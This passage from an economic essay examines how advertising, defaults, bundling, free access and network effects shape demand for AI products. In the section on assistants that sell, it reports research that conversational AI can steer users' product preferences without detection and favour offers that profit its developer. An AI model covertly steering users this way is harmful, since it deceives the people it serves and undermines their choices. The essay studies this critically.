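Experiments at eBay gave similar results for online advertising. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015), by Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, reports that when eBay stopped paying for advertisements beside searches for its own name, nearly everyone who would have clicked on them clicked on the free link instead. eBay then switched off its other Google search advertisements in a random selection of American regions, and sales there hardly fell. The advertisements brought in people who were new to eBay or rarely used it, but eBay spent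 most of the money on clicks by regular customers who would have come anyway.

Galbraith took the size of advertising budgets as a sign of how far producers create wants. Shapiro and colleagues weaken that inference, because companies evidently spend large sums on advertisements that sell very little. They suggest that managers may fear for their careers if they admit that a campaign failed, or may trust older estimates that exaggerate the effect of advertising. Their findings support Hayek's view that a producer cannot determine what people want. But a study of week-to-week differences cannot detect what decades of advertising by all producers together have done to people's tastes.

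### New products and whole categories

The 288 brands were mostly established, and Shapiro and colleagues caution that their results need not apply to new products. Most shoppers already have an opinion of an established brand such as Coca-Cola. In the 1980s, researchers used cable television to show different amounts of advertising to randomly chosen households. Leonard Lodish and colleagues reported in *How T.V. Advertising Works* (1995) that the elasticity averaged 0.05 for established products and was about five times as high for new ones. At an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the advertising raises sales by nearly a fifth. This substantial effect fits what Ackerberg found for yogurt and what eBay found for new customers.

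A new brand can still grow entirely by taking sales from its rivals, so the speed of AI deployment depends more on whether advertising enlarges the whole market. Some of the best evidence comes from prescription drugs, which American companies may advertise on television. Bradley Shapiro's *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals* (2018) again used the borders between television markets, and found that advertising one antidepressant also raised sales of its competitors. *Ask Your Doctor?* (2019), by Michael Sinkinson and Amanda Starc, studied drugs that lower cholesterol, using the fact that political advertisements displace drug advertisements on television before elections. It found that advertised brands took sales from each other, but that their advertising also raised sales of unadvertised drugs in the same class.

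Advertising can therefore raise demand for a whole class of products even when the companies paying for it are competing for customers. But patients need a doctor's prescription, which limits advertising's effect, and some may simply have learned that their condition was treatable. There is also a free-rider problem, because each company has less reason to pay to enlarge the market if some of the new customers go to competitors. This problem is smallest for a company that already has most of the customers, as OpenAI long did among chatbots.

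Bagwell found mixed evidence in other industries. Some studies linked industry-wide advertising to higher total sales of American cars and oranges, but a study of British instant coffee found no such effect. For American cigarettes, one study found an effect and three did not. Neil Borden, who examined many industries in the 1940s, thought that social conditions set the long-run trend in demand for a type of product and that advertising reinforced it. The effect of advertising on sales also fades, on average within six to nine months. If the same holds for AI, a burst of advertising could bring some purchases forward, but sellers would have to keep advertising to keep demand higher than it would otherwise be, unless the new customers formed a habit.

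In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Molinari and Turino built a model of the American economy and fitted it to quarterly figures from 1976 to 2006 to test whether advertising raises total consumption. They estimate that it raises consumption by 6.79 per cent in the long run and hours worked by 11 per cent, because people work more to buy more. In the model, this leaves households worse off, since the extra goods don't make up for the extra work.

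This is close to what Galbraith feared, but the result follows partly from Molinari and Turino's assumption that advertising persuades people by making them dissatisfied with what they already consume. They used data to estimate how far companies' advertisements merely take customers from one another, and the increase in consumption depends heavily on that estimate. Earlier researchers had asked the simpler question of whether changes in advertising come before or after changes in consumption. Some found both, and the results as a whole were inconclusive.

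### What AI companies spend on advertising

AI companies now advertise heavily, and AI featured in 23 per cent of the advertisements at the 2026 Super Bowl. Estimates of their spending cover different companies and media. eWeek's *OpenAI Eyes 60-Second Super Bowl Ad as AI Competition Heats Up* and Tech Brew (2026) give totals for 2025, both with television figures from the measurement firm iSpot. Marketing Brew (2026) tracks individual companies' spending into April 2026, and Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* covers AI brands as a group, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower.

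| Advertising in the United States | Period | Spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television, by companies including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity | 2025 | $333.6 million, up 43% | eWeek |
| Digital, by the same companies | 2025 | $426 million, more than triple the 2024 figure | eWeek |
| Television advertisements for AI, by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Microsoft | 2025 | $382.8 million | Tech Brew |
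| All AI brands | First quarter of 2026 | $424 million, more than triple a year earlier | Marketing Brew |
| Television, by OpenAI | 1 January to 20 April 2026 | $64.9 million (all of 2025: $65.5 million) | Marketing Brew |
| Television, by Microsoft | 1 January to 20 April 2026 | $34.4 million (all of 2025: $61.1 million) | Marketing Brew |

The first two rows add up to about $760 million, which is not much for products with so many users. General Motors alone spent $2.14 billion on advertising in 2001, according to Bagwell. About half of American adults now use chatbots, so the 2025 total comes to between five and six dollars per user, less than a third of the price of a $20 monthly subscription. These figures leave out news coverage, which costs the companies little, and AI features turned on by default in software people use for other reasons.

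Most users also came before most of the advertising. ChatGPT attracted its first 100 million users with hardly any advertising, and OpenAI did not buy its first Super Bowl advertisement until February 2025, for about $14 million. By then, well over 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Galbraith thought that advertising worked only on people who did not already know what they wanted. By that test, much of the early demand for chatbots looks genuine. His other explanation of how demand is created, that people come to want what their neighbours consume, fits ChatGPT's early growth better. Hayek would have called this learning from other people's experience.

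The cause of the growth since then is harder to determine. The companies' combined spending on television and digital advertising more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI rose from about 45 to 55 per cent, an increase of roughly a fifth. With the elasticity that Lodish and colleagues found for new products, advertising could account for nearly all of that increase. But the products also improved over the same period, and companies tend to advertise more when business is good, so advertising may have caused none of it.

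Differences between countries might help settle whether advertising drives adoption. According to Sensor Tower, generative AI brands cut their digital advertising in France, Germany and Spain in the second quarter of 2025, compared with the second half of 2024, and sharply increased it in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. If advertising does drive adoption, growth should have slowed in the first three countries relative to the others. A fair test would have to account for companies choosing where to advertise, the same problem Shapiro and colleagues faced with groceries, and for Sensor Tower tracking different media in different countries.

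Competition between AI companies looks more like the fight for customers that Hayek described. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent nine times as much on advertising as a year earlier, yet by September ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini and Claude (Guaglione, 2026, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*). OpenAI's spending did not guarantee that people would prefer ChatGPT. But Anthropic, which makes Claude, had increased its advertising nearly thirteenfold, so advertising may have helped move customers between chatbots.

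### Assistants that sell

Some AI companies also sell advertising. Anthropic used its first Super Bowl ad to promise that Claude would not carry ads, while OpenAI has spent much of 2026 trying to attract advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* describes a rapid series of new advertising products. The price cuts suggest that advertisers were not willing to pay what OpenAI first asked. Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reports on ads in both Google's AI answers and ChatGPT. The head of the advertising company Criteo expects many other AI platforms to follow, according to Digital Journal's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026), though his company would benefit if they did.

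An assistant that recommends shoes can speed up AI deployment through the money it earns, but not by selling more shoes. If advertisers pay for each conversation, a developer can afford to serve people who would never pay for the assistant themselves, and the developer's growth depends partly on how much advertisers value its users' attention. The user is then like a television viewer who believes he votes for programmes by watching them. An assistant can also promote AI itself, for example by suggesting a more expensive plan or another AI product.

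Assistants may also be better at selling than television. On a page of search results, a shopper can try to tell the advertisements from the rest. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that in a chat the same model answers the question, chooses which products to mention and decides how to describe them. It can adapt its wording to each reply, and users may trust it as an impartial adviser. An assistant could also use these abilities to help the shopper, by warning her about a misleading claim or finding a product that suits her better than the one with the highest profit margin. Whether it does depends largely on what its developer earns from the sale.

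In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Tobias Werner and colleagues found that conversational AI could significantly shift people's preferences between products without their noticing. Hayek assumed that people could see rival offers and choose between them. A shopper who doesn't realise that her assistant is favouring one offer is in a weaker position than someone watching a television commercial, who knows that the company paid for it.

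It is less clear how often assistants steer real purchases. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examines what can be learned from a transcript about a recommendation and the buyer's reaction to it. An experimenter can measure what people think before and after a conversation and compare groups who talked to different assistants, but a transcript usually allows no such comparison. A user who writes "thanks, I'll get that one" may have wanted it from the start, or may never buy it.

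Some assistants go further and make the purchase themselves. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues gave AI agents shopping tasks in a simulated online store and varied what the agents saw. The agents tended to avoid products marked as sponsored but favoured those the store endorsed, and a product's position on the page affected whether they chose it. Sellers could also gain market share by adjusting their product descriptions to appeal to the agents. The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products. Those favourites could change sharply when a developer updated the model, so a seller could lose many of its customers even if the customers' own preferences stayed the same.

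## Defaults, bundles and free access: use without a purchase decision

Many people who use AI never decided to buy it. A company can switch on an AI feature in a product they already use, add one to a subscription they already pay for, or give an AI product away. Each of these adds users without the decision to buy that the third premise assumes, and leaves the seller knowing less about how much people want AI.

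### AI answers in Google Search

AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of Google's results, are probably the AI product that most people have encountered. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) puts their reach at more than two billion users, some of whom may not realise that AI wrote the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that about 18 per cent of the searches in one panel study produced an overview in spring 2025. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that the share of American searches with an overview rose from 15 to 43 per cent in the year to July 2026. Google decides when to show overviews, so this increase is weak evidence that searchers wanted more of them.

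When a company switches a feature on by default, it doesn't learn whether people would have asked for it. Google can still watch what searchers do after they see an AI overview, but their behaviour is hard to interpret. If they click on fewer links, the overview may have answered their question, or they may have given up.

In January 2026, Agarwal and Sen had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 links to outside websites, against 0.61 for those whose overviews were hidden. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, they put the drop at 39.8 per cent.

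People evidently read the overviews, but those who lost them searched just as often as those who kept them, and rated their searches just as highly for quality and ease. More than 95 per cent of people in both groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. Someone who doesn't notice losing a product probably wouldn't pay much for it, although an overview might save a few seconds per search that nobody remembers in a survey two weeks later.

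Agarwal and Sen also sent 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query. Many more of them dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, even though they could lose a bonus payment, and others installed another that forces Google to show plain web results. Some people will therefore reject a default if they dislike it enough. Google would soon notice dislike that strong, but it can't easily tell mild dislike from mild approval.

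Meta has placed its assistant inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. The almost one billion monthly users Zuckerberg cited in 2025 could include people who tapped on the assistant while looking for an old message. Companies may also give refusals less weight than taps. In *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI* (Digital Trends), Vargas (2026) complains that apps go on offering AI to people who keep dismissing it. A dismissal is about the clearest sign of weak demand a free app can get, and a company that repeats the offer the next day is ignoring it.

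### Microsoft 365 Copilot

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft began telling Australians with a Personal or Family subscription to Microsoft 365, its office software package, that their plans would now include its AI assistant, Copilot, and cost more. The yearly price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan, according to Capital Brief's *ACCC takes Microsoft to court for misleading 2.7m Microsoft 365 subscribers*.

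A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued Microsoft. The ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* alleges that the company told about 2.7 million customers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, when they could have kept their old features at the old price on a "Classic" plan. Subscribers found out about that plan only once they began to cancel, according to JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025). The regulator asked the Federal Court for redress, injunctions and penalties, for which the maximum is at least A$50 million per breach. Microsoft first said it was reviewing the complaint, according to RTTNews' *Australia sues Microsoft over misleading AI-linked price hikes for 365 subscriptions*.

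Whatever the law makes of it, simple arithmetic shows what a seller loses by bundling. Let V be what a year of the old package is worth to a subscriber and C what Copilot adds. She renews the Personal plan if

V + C ≥ 159

A subscriber who values the old package at A$200 and Copilot at nothing will renew, and so will one who values the package at A$100 and Copilot at A$60. Microsoft then has two customers with Copilot but can't tell from the renewals which of them wanted it. If it had offered both plans side by side, subscribers who thought Copilot was worth at least A$50 a year would have chosen the more expensive plan and the others would have chosen Classic, so Microsoft could have counted each group.

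Bundles are common, and many are good value. A newspaper reader pays for the crossword whether or not she does it. Microsoft can see how often subscribers open Copilot, which is better evidence of demand for it than renewals are. But subscribers have already paid, so even someone who thinks Copilot is worth two dollars a year may open it now and then.

### Free chatbots

Using a free chatbot shows more interest than scrolling past an AI Overview, because a person has to open the chatbot and type something. But most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so their use shows only that they find ChatGPT worth their time.

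Removing the purchase decision affects how much control consumers have. Suppose that 100 people value a chatbot at amounts spread evenly between nothing and $50 a month. At a price of $20, 60 of them subscribe. If they all come to value it a fifth less, the range shrinks to between nothing and $40, and only 50 subscribe. The seller loses a sixth of its customers and has good reason to notice. If the chatbot is free, all 100 use it both before and after the change. They may use it for fewer hours, and fewer may upgrade to a paid plan, so the developer still learns something, but the number of users stays the same. While investors and advertisers cover the cost of free access, users' enthusiasm can fall considerably without many of them leaving.

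Search engines are also free, and economists have measured how strongly people prefer theirs by paying them to switch. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied 1,461 Americans who searched on desktop computers in 2024, nearly all of them with Google. The researchers asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it, and only 1.2 per cent chose Microsoft's Bing. But when they offered other Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, Bing's share of searches rose to 31 per cent for $1, 64 per cent for $10 and 74 per cent for $25.

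Almost everyone preferred Google, but for many the preference was worth less than a dollar, while about a quarter of searches stayed on Google even at $25. Google's market share when search is free doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. The one-dollar group had only 74 members, and Bing is a close substitute for Google, whereas someone who gave up chatbots altogether might lose much more. A similar experiment with chatbots would measure demand better than a count of their users.

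Quality also had only a weak effect on use. For some people who had accepted $10 to try Bing, the researchers secretly reversed the order of its results, putting the worst links on top. These people rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by a statistically insignificant 3.4 percentage points.

### Firefox's off switch

Mozilla came close to asking Firefox users whether they wanted AI when it let them turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, its chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), writes that Mozilla rushed out these controls, soon known as the "kill switch", after a backlash when he talked about bringing AI into the browser, even though he had said the features were optional. He reports that "almost nobody used" the switch. In the months after the launch, about 1 per cent of users turned AI off completely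 and 3 per cent turned off particular features. Users were more likely to turn off features that resembled generative AI, while most found translation useful.

A believer in consumer sovereignty could take this as proof that a loud minority objected and everyone else was content. Enzor-DeMeo thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that people love AI. He cites a Pew survey in which 59 per cent of American adults were not confident that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and says users value having a way to opt out. This reading suits him because Mozilla competes with Google partly by promising users control, but people can value an opt-out without using it.

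His percentages fit at least four explanations. Users may like the features, may not know about the switch, may dislike the features but never get round to turning them off, or may hardly care. Mozilla could tell these apart by running three tests on random samples of its users:

| Explanation | Tell people about the switch | Make them choose on or off | Ship Firefox with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
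| Contentment | Few turn AI off | Most keep it on | Most turn it on |
| Ignorance | Many turn AI off | Many turn it off | Few turn it on |
| Inertia | Few turn AI off | Many turn it off | Few turn it on |
| Indifference | Few turn AI off | Answers split, and a small payment changes them | Few turn it on |

A user may like translation and not know that Firefox has a chatbot, so mixed cases are likely. It would also help to know how many people use the features, because someone who has never opened an optional AI sidebar has little reason to look for the switch that removes it.

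Websites were just as slow to leave AI Overviews. Until 2026 a site could keep its content out of them only by giving up search traffic. After an order from the British competition authority, Google introduced a setting that lets sites opt out without losing that traffic, and opened it to all websites on 31 August. Liu found that, of 14,871 sites that already blocked AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect text), more than 99.5 per cent still appeared in overviews a week later. By mid-November there was still no sign of sites leaving in large numbers.

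Ignorance is a less convincing explanation here, at least for sites whose owners had written their own rules against AI crawlers. Liu suggests that a site that leaves loses some visitors and its place goes to a competitor. Its owner may therefore be right to stay despite disliking AI Overviews. This explanation doesn't apply to Firefox users, who give up nothing to a rival by turning AI off, but it shows that people can choose not to opt out, even when doing so is free, for reasons other than approval.

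### Choosing compared with keeping a preset

The closest thing to the missing Firefox tests is an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which tested whether Google owed its dominance to being the default on most browsers. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users switched when asked to choose, which suggests that the rest were content with Google, given what they knew about Bing. A European rule that made Google show Android users a choice of search engines had a similarly small effect. But 14 per cent of Bing users, many of whom had it because it came with Microsoft's browser, moved to Google when asked, so inertia had kept a fair number of them on Bing.

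Other Google users accepted $10 to make Bing their default for two days. After that, nobody paid them, reminded them or asked them anything. They still made 66 per cent of their searches on Bing after a week and 46 per cent after two months. Among those who stayed with Bing and answered a final survey, 38 per cent said they preferred it, while 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble. Together, these figures suggest that about a fifth of the people who changed their default were still using Bing two months later because they had not got round to switching back.

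The researchers estimate that 34 per cent of users never pay attention to their choice of search engine. If the same share of Firefox users paid no attention to its AI settings, only about a third of those who object to the AI features would have left them on for that reason. If the 1 per cent and the 3 per cent are different people, 4 per cent turned something off. Allowing for inattention would raise that to about 6 per cent, still a small minority.

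Many more users could dislike Firefox's AI features without knowing they can turn them off. Allcott and colleagues had walked their participants through the browser's settings, so everyone knew how to change back, whereas a Firefox user who doesn't follow technology news may never have heard of the switch. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published a guide to such settings, *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training Made by Big Tech*, which suggests that they can be hard to find. It isn't clear how many users had heard of Mozilla's controls, so it is hard to conclude more than that few people disliked Firefox's AI enough to look for a way to remove it.

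### Limiting AI and avoiding it

Far more people say they hold back from AI than the Firefox figures suggest. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,055 British adults by the polling firm Deltapoll, carried out from 12 to 15 June 2026. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 42 per cent "deliberately limit the amount of AI they use", including some who are positive about it. The most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance, which 29 per cent gave. Another 22 per cent preferred to keep working the way they do now. Seventy per cent thought it would be "difficult or impossible" to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

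Both questions are broad. A person who refuses to use chatbots limits her use of AI, and so does one who uses them all day but keeps her medical records out of them. People can also be exposed to AI without using it, for example by seeing an AI-generated picture. The 70 per cent is therefore not the share of people who feel forced to use AI. It also combines those who think avoidance is impossible with those who think it is only hard.

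The survey and the Firefox figures can both be right, because most ways of limiting AI use don't involve turning off a setting. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) recommends not generating pointless AI images and ignoring patchy AI summaries. If someone follows that advice and scrolls past ten AI Overviews a day, a count of searches with overviews will still include all ten. A company that relies on such counts can overlook much of the public's reluctance to use AI.

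People who use AI regularly can also be reluctant to use it. Young adults were more likely both to use AI regularly and to limit their use. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half use it every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. The student newspaper Roar News quotes a respondent to the June survey who wrote that "although I use it every day I really wish it wasn't a thing". That respondent would count as a keen adopter in any of the usage figures.

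### Trying first and choosing later

Defenders of defaults and free access can reasonably reply that AI may be what economists call an experience good, a product that people can judge only by using it. If so, giving it away or switching it on by default may be the best way for buyers to find out what they want.

The search experiment supports this surprisingly strongly, since everybody already knew what a search engine was. Google users who accepted payment to try Bing for two weeks came to think better of it. When Allcott and colleagues then let them choose without further payment, 33 per cent of those who had switched stayed with Bing, compared with the 1.2 per cent who had chosen it without a trial. Those who stayed could give several reasons: 66 per cent said that Bing was better than they had expected, and 57 per cent said that they had got used to it. A company can also use a free trial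 to create a habit.

A seller can learn what people want from a trial only if those people face a real choice afterwards. Participants who completed a two-week trial of Bing then had to choose a search engine, and by the last week of the study they made 35 per cent of their searches on Bing. The figure was 46 per cent among those who had changed their default to Bing for two days and never faced a choice. The two-day group had less time to learn to like Bing, so its higher share probably reflects people neglecting to switch back more than preference, though the two offers may also have attracted somewhat different people.

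Allcott and colleagues used their results to estimate how different rules would affect the American desktop market. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise its share by 39 percentage points but leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never switch back. If browsers started with Bing and later asked users to choose, Google's share would fall by 15 points and the average consumer would be no worse off.

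An AI company could do the same by turning a feature on for a month and then asking each user whether to keep it. Users could learn what the feature is good for, and the company would find out how many want it. The company would also lose some of the users it now counts, which gives it a reason not to ask.

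## Network effects and switching costs

Even someone who chose an AI product freely may find it hard to give up, because her friends or colleagues use it or because she has put months of work into it. The fourth premise, that refusing or leaving is easy, is then false, and she may keep using the product after she stops thinking it's worth the price.

### What makes a product hard to leave

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace both switching costs and network effects to buyers wanting compatibility. A switching cost arises when a buyer wants her new purchases to work with her old ones. For example, a photographer with ten years of pictures in one company's format will hesitate to buy another company's software. A network effect arises when she wants to be compatible with other users. It is direct if she benefits from the other users themselves, as with a telephone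 or a language, and indirect if more users attract more sellers, as when a popular games console gets more games.

Learning from user data can have a similar effect. In her slides *Opportunities and Challenges for AI Adoption*, the Stanford economist Susan Athey lists a "usage data flywheel" among the possible barriers to entry in AI. A company with many users sees where its product fails and improves it, which attracts more users. Users benefit from each other's data even if they have never met.

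A person can accept a switching cost and leave a product, but she can't overcome a direct network effect alone. She can install a new messaging app in a minute, but she can't use it to message her family until they install it too. Chatbots mostly lack this problem, because a chatbot drafts a letter equally well whether or not the user's friends use it. Indirect network effects matter more for AI, since software companies have the most reason to connect their products to the assistants with the most users.

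### Critical mass

In 1974, Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, modeled how a direct network effect affects demand, with a video telephone service in mind. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs’ 1974 Model of Facebook*, introduces a reprint of Rohlfs's paper and argues that it fits internet services better than most later research does.

In the simplest version, what a person would pay equals her keenness multiplied by n, the share of the population that has joined. Keenness varies evenly across the population from zero to v, and the keenest join first. Once a share n has joined, the least keen member has a keenness of v(1 − n), so the most she would pay is

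v·n(1 − n)

In the expression vn(1 − n), the factor n makes the service worth more as the network grows, while (1 − n) reflects that each new member is less keen on the service than the last. With v at 100, the value Rohlfs used, and a price of 16, the marginal member is just willing to pay when n is 0.2 or 0.8. Zero is also an equilibrium, because nobody pays for a telephone with nobody to call.

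Suppose that 15 per cent have joined. The marginal member would pay only 12.75, so she leaves. That makes the service worth less to everyone else, and people go on leaving until the network is empty. At 30 per cent she would pay 21, so more people join, and growth continues until four-fifths of the population are members. The 20 per cent mark is the critical mass, the share a network must pass before it can grow unaided. It rises with the price:

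| Price (v = 100) | Critical mass | Share at which growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% |
| 16 | 20% | 80% |
| 24 | 40% | 60% |
| Above 25 | Out of reach | The network empties |

The critical-mass threshold disappears when a service is free, because even a tiny network is worth something to almost everyone and costs nothing to join. Rohlfs suggested giving a new service free to a selected group for a limited time, but warned that giving it to too few people would be "worse than useless". He also suggested a low introductory price that rises as the network grows. A company that can afford either method can launch a product that would have failed at full price. Buyers then lose one of their best chances to stop a technology, which is to keep it below critical mass by not joining.

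In the model, consumers also have little control over the speed of deployment when demand falls slightly, but a great deal when it nears the point at which the network collapses. If everyone becomes a fifth less keen and the price stays at 16, membership settles at about 72 per cent instead of 80, a loss of a tenth of the users. If keenness falls by 36 per cent, half the population remains, and any further fall empties the network completely. Consumers cannot tell from their own bills how close the point of collapse is.

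Real networks are sturdier than this, since most people care about a few contacts rather than the whole population. Rohlfs thought the telephone got started largely through pairs of people who wanted to talk to each other. Facebook similarly opened at one university after another, and Schmalensee remarks that it could have copied this strategy from Rohlfs's paper.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) extended the analysis to rival firms. In its model, a buyer's choice depends on how large she expects each network to become, so a product can win simply because buyers widely expect it to.

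### Adoption that is too slow or too fast

Network effects can also lead buyers to adopt a technology faster or slower than they would if they decided together, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility*.

Suppose a hundred firms exchange documents in an old format. A new format would save each firm $10 a day once everyone used it, but the first firm to switch would lose $15 a day because its partners couldn't read its files. No firm will switch first, even though all of them want the change. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia". Slow adoption in such a market is not evidence of weak demand.

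The opposite case, "excess momentum", begins with new firms that have no old files and pick whichever format suits them. As their numbers grow, suppliers stop supporting the old format and strand the firms that depend on it. The new firms have no reason to consider that loss, so the change may go through even if the old users lose more than the new ones gain. *Inefficient Standard Adoption* (Clements, 2004) finds that every generation of buyers likewise ignores how its choice harms or benefits earlier and later generations. A company that owns the new standard doesn't correct this, because it can't capture all of the future gains and so has its own incentives to promote the standard too much or too little.

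Both stories could apply to AI. Firms may put off using AI agents to deal with each other until they agree on a common way for agents to exchange orders and invoices, even if they all want to start now. A bank may close its old telephone menu because most new customers prefer an AI assistant.

### Early luck and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied competing technologies in the 1980s, showed how chance can determine which one wins. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to value technology A $10 more than technology B or the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds $1 to its value for the next one. At first, buyers choose the technology they prefer. But once A is 11 buyers ahead, even those who prefer B choose A, so A's lead keeps growing.

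When buyers arrive in random order, one of the two technologies eventually gets 11 buyers ahead. This takes 121 buyers on average, and everyone after them gets the technology that happened to take the lead, even if the other had more room to improve. Farrell and Klemperer call this "excess early power". It limits what later buyers can control, although a market may adopt the wrong technology as quickly as the right one.

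Paul David, the historian of factory electrification, made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited United States Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days. If those results were right, typists and offices were stuck with an inferior keyboard that none of them could profitably abandon alone.

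The evidence for Dvorak's layout is weak. The Navy selected just fourteen typists for its 1944 study, according to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, a web page at MIT. *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, another popular account, reports that some of the Navy's figures showed speed gains of up to 75 per cent. It also reports that a 1956 study by the General Services Administration, a federal agency, found QWERTY at least as efficient. Later research found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

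Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined these experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. The Navy had compared dissimilar groups of typists and measured their progress differently. It used the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but averaged the first four and the last four days for the QWERTY group, which understated the QWERTY group's progress.

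David's argument also has a problem even if the Navy was right. An employer that could recover the cost of retraining in ten days had no need to wait for others to switch. It could have bought Dvorak machines for its own typing pool and kept the savings. Hardly any employers did, which suggests that the savings were small, though some may have feared losing the typists they had retrained. Computers can now change layout without new equipment, and most people still haven't switched.

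QWERTY was the leading example of harmful lock-in, in which users stay with a product they would not choose afresh because switching costs are too high. One example can't establish how common such lock-in is, but the weakness of this one is a reason to ask for evidence in each new case. Farrell and Klemperer separate the question of whether QWERTY won a fair contest from whether switching now would be worthwhile. Users may be right to stay with a slightly worse product if switching costs exceed the gain. For AI, too, a large market share doesn't establish lock-in unless many of the users would prefer something else.

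### How easily firms change AI suppliers

Software developers can easily change models. Many use OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects their programs to models from many companies. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, and that new models gain most of their users within weeks. Some new models took users from rivals, while others mainly brought in new users.

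By the summer of 2026, large companies had also begun to shop around. That spring, technology executives had praised staff for using as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process and generate) as possible. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, reports that the bills ended this practice. A consultant at Bain described clients spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month in total, and said that such costs had been doubling almost every other month. Many companies responded with "model routing", in which software sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model.

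Much of that work has gone to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best are Chinese. AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 per cent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend $1 million on AI over the year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has started to move some users' requests to open models.

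AI suppliers behave as though customers might leave at any moment. 锦缎's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Wall Street Journal* report, cites the head of Pylon, a customer-service start-up, who sees no loyalty among customers. One AI company had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free credits. The legal start-up Harvey uses a Chinese model for routine work, and that model calls one of Anthropic's when a task is too hard.

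These examples come from the customers most likely to switch. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of all tokens in August 2026 on a similar marketplace run by the software company Vercel. But developers who use such a marketplace have already chosen a service that makes changing models easy. Elsewhere in business, open-weight models are still "far from the norm" and many firms are only experimenting with them, according to Kulp (2026) in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*.

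Customers can benefit from the threat of switching even if they never switch. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models cap what the leading developers can charge, even with a small share of the market.

### How attached consumers are to their chatbots

ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in 2026, but people weren't necessarily leaving it. According to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent of the market at the start of the summer, with 1.1 billion users. Gemini had 27.7 per cent and 662 million, and Claude had 10.3 per cent and 245 million. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives the same total, about 2.4 billion. Sensor Tower apparently adds up the users of each assistant, so a person who uses two of them is counted twice. ChatGPT's share would then fall whenever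 one of its users also tried Gemini, even if that person kept using ChatGPT as much as before.

Other measures put ChatGPT further ahead. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) gives it 56.4 per cent of web traffic to AI chatbots, using Similarweb's data. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that estimate, of more than 81 per cent, for September across the websites and apps of six services. The firms' methods differ, but the figures are consistent with many people keeping a second chatbot and using ChatGPT for most tasks. They may prefer it, or they may stay from habit, as some of the people who had tried Bing did.

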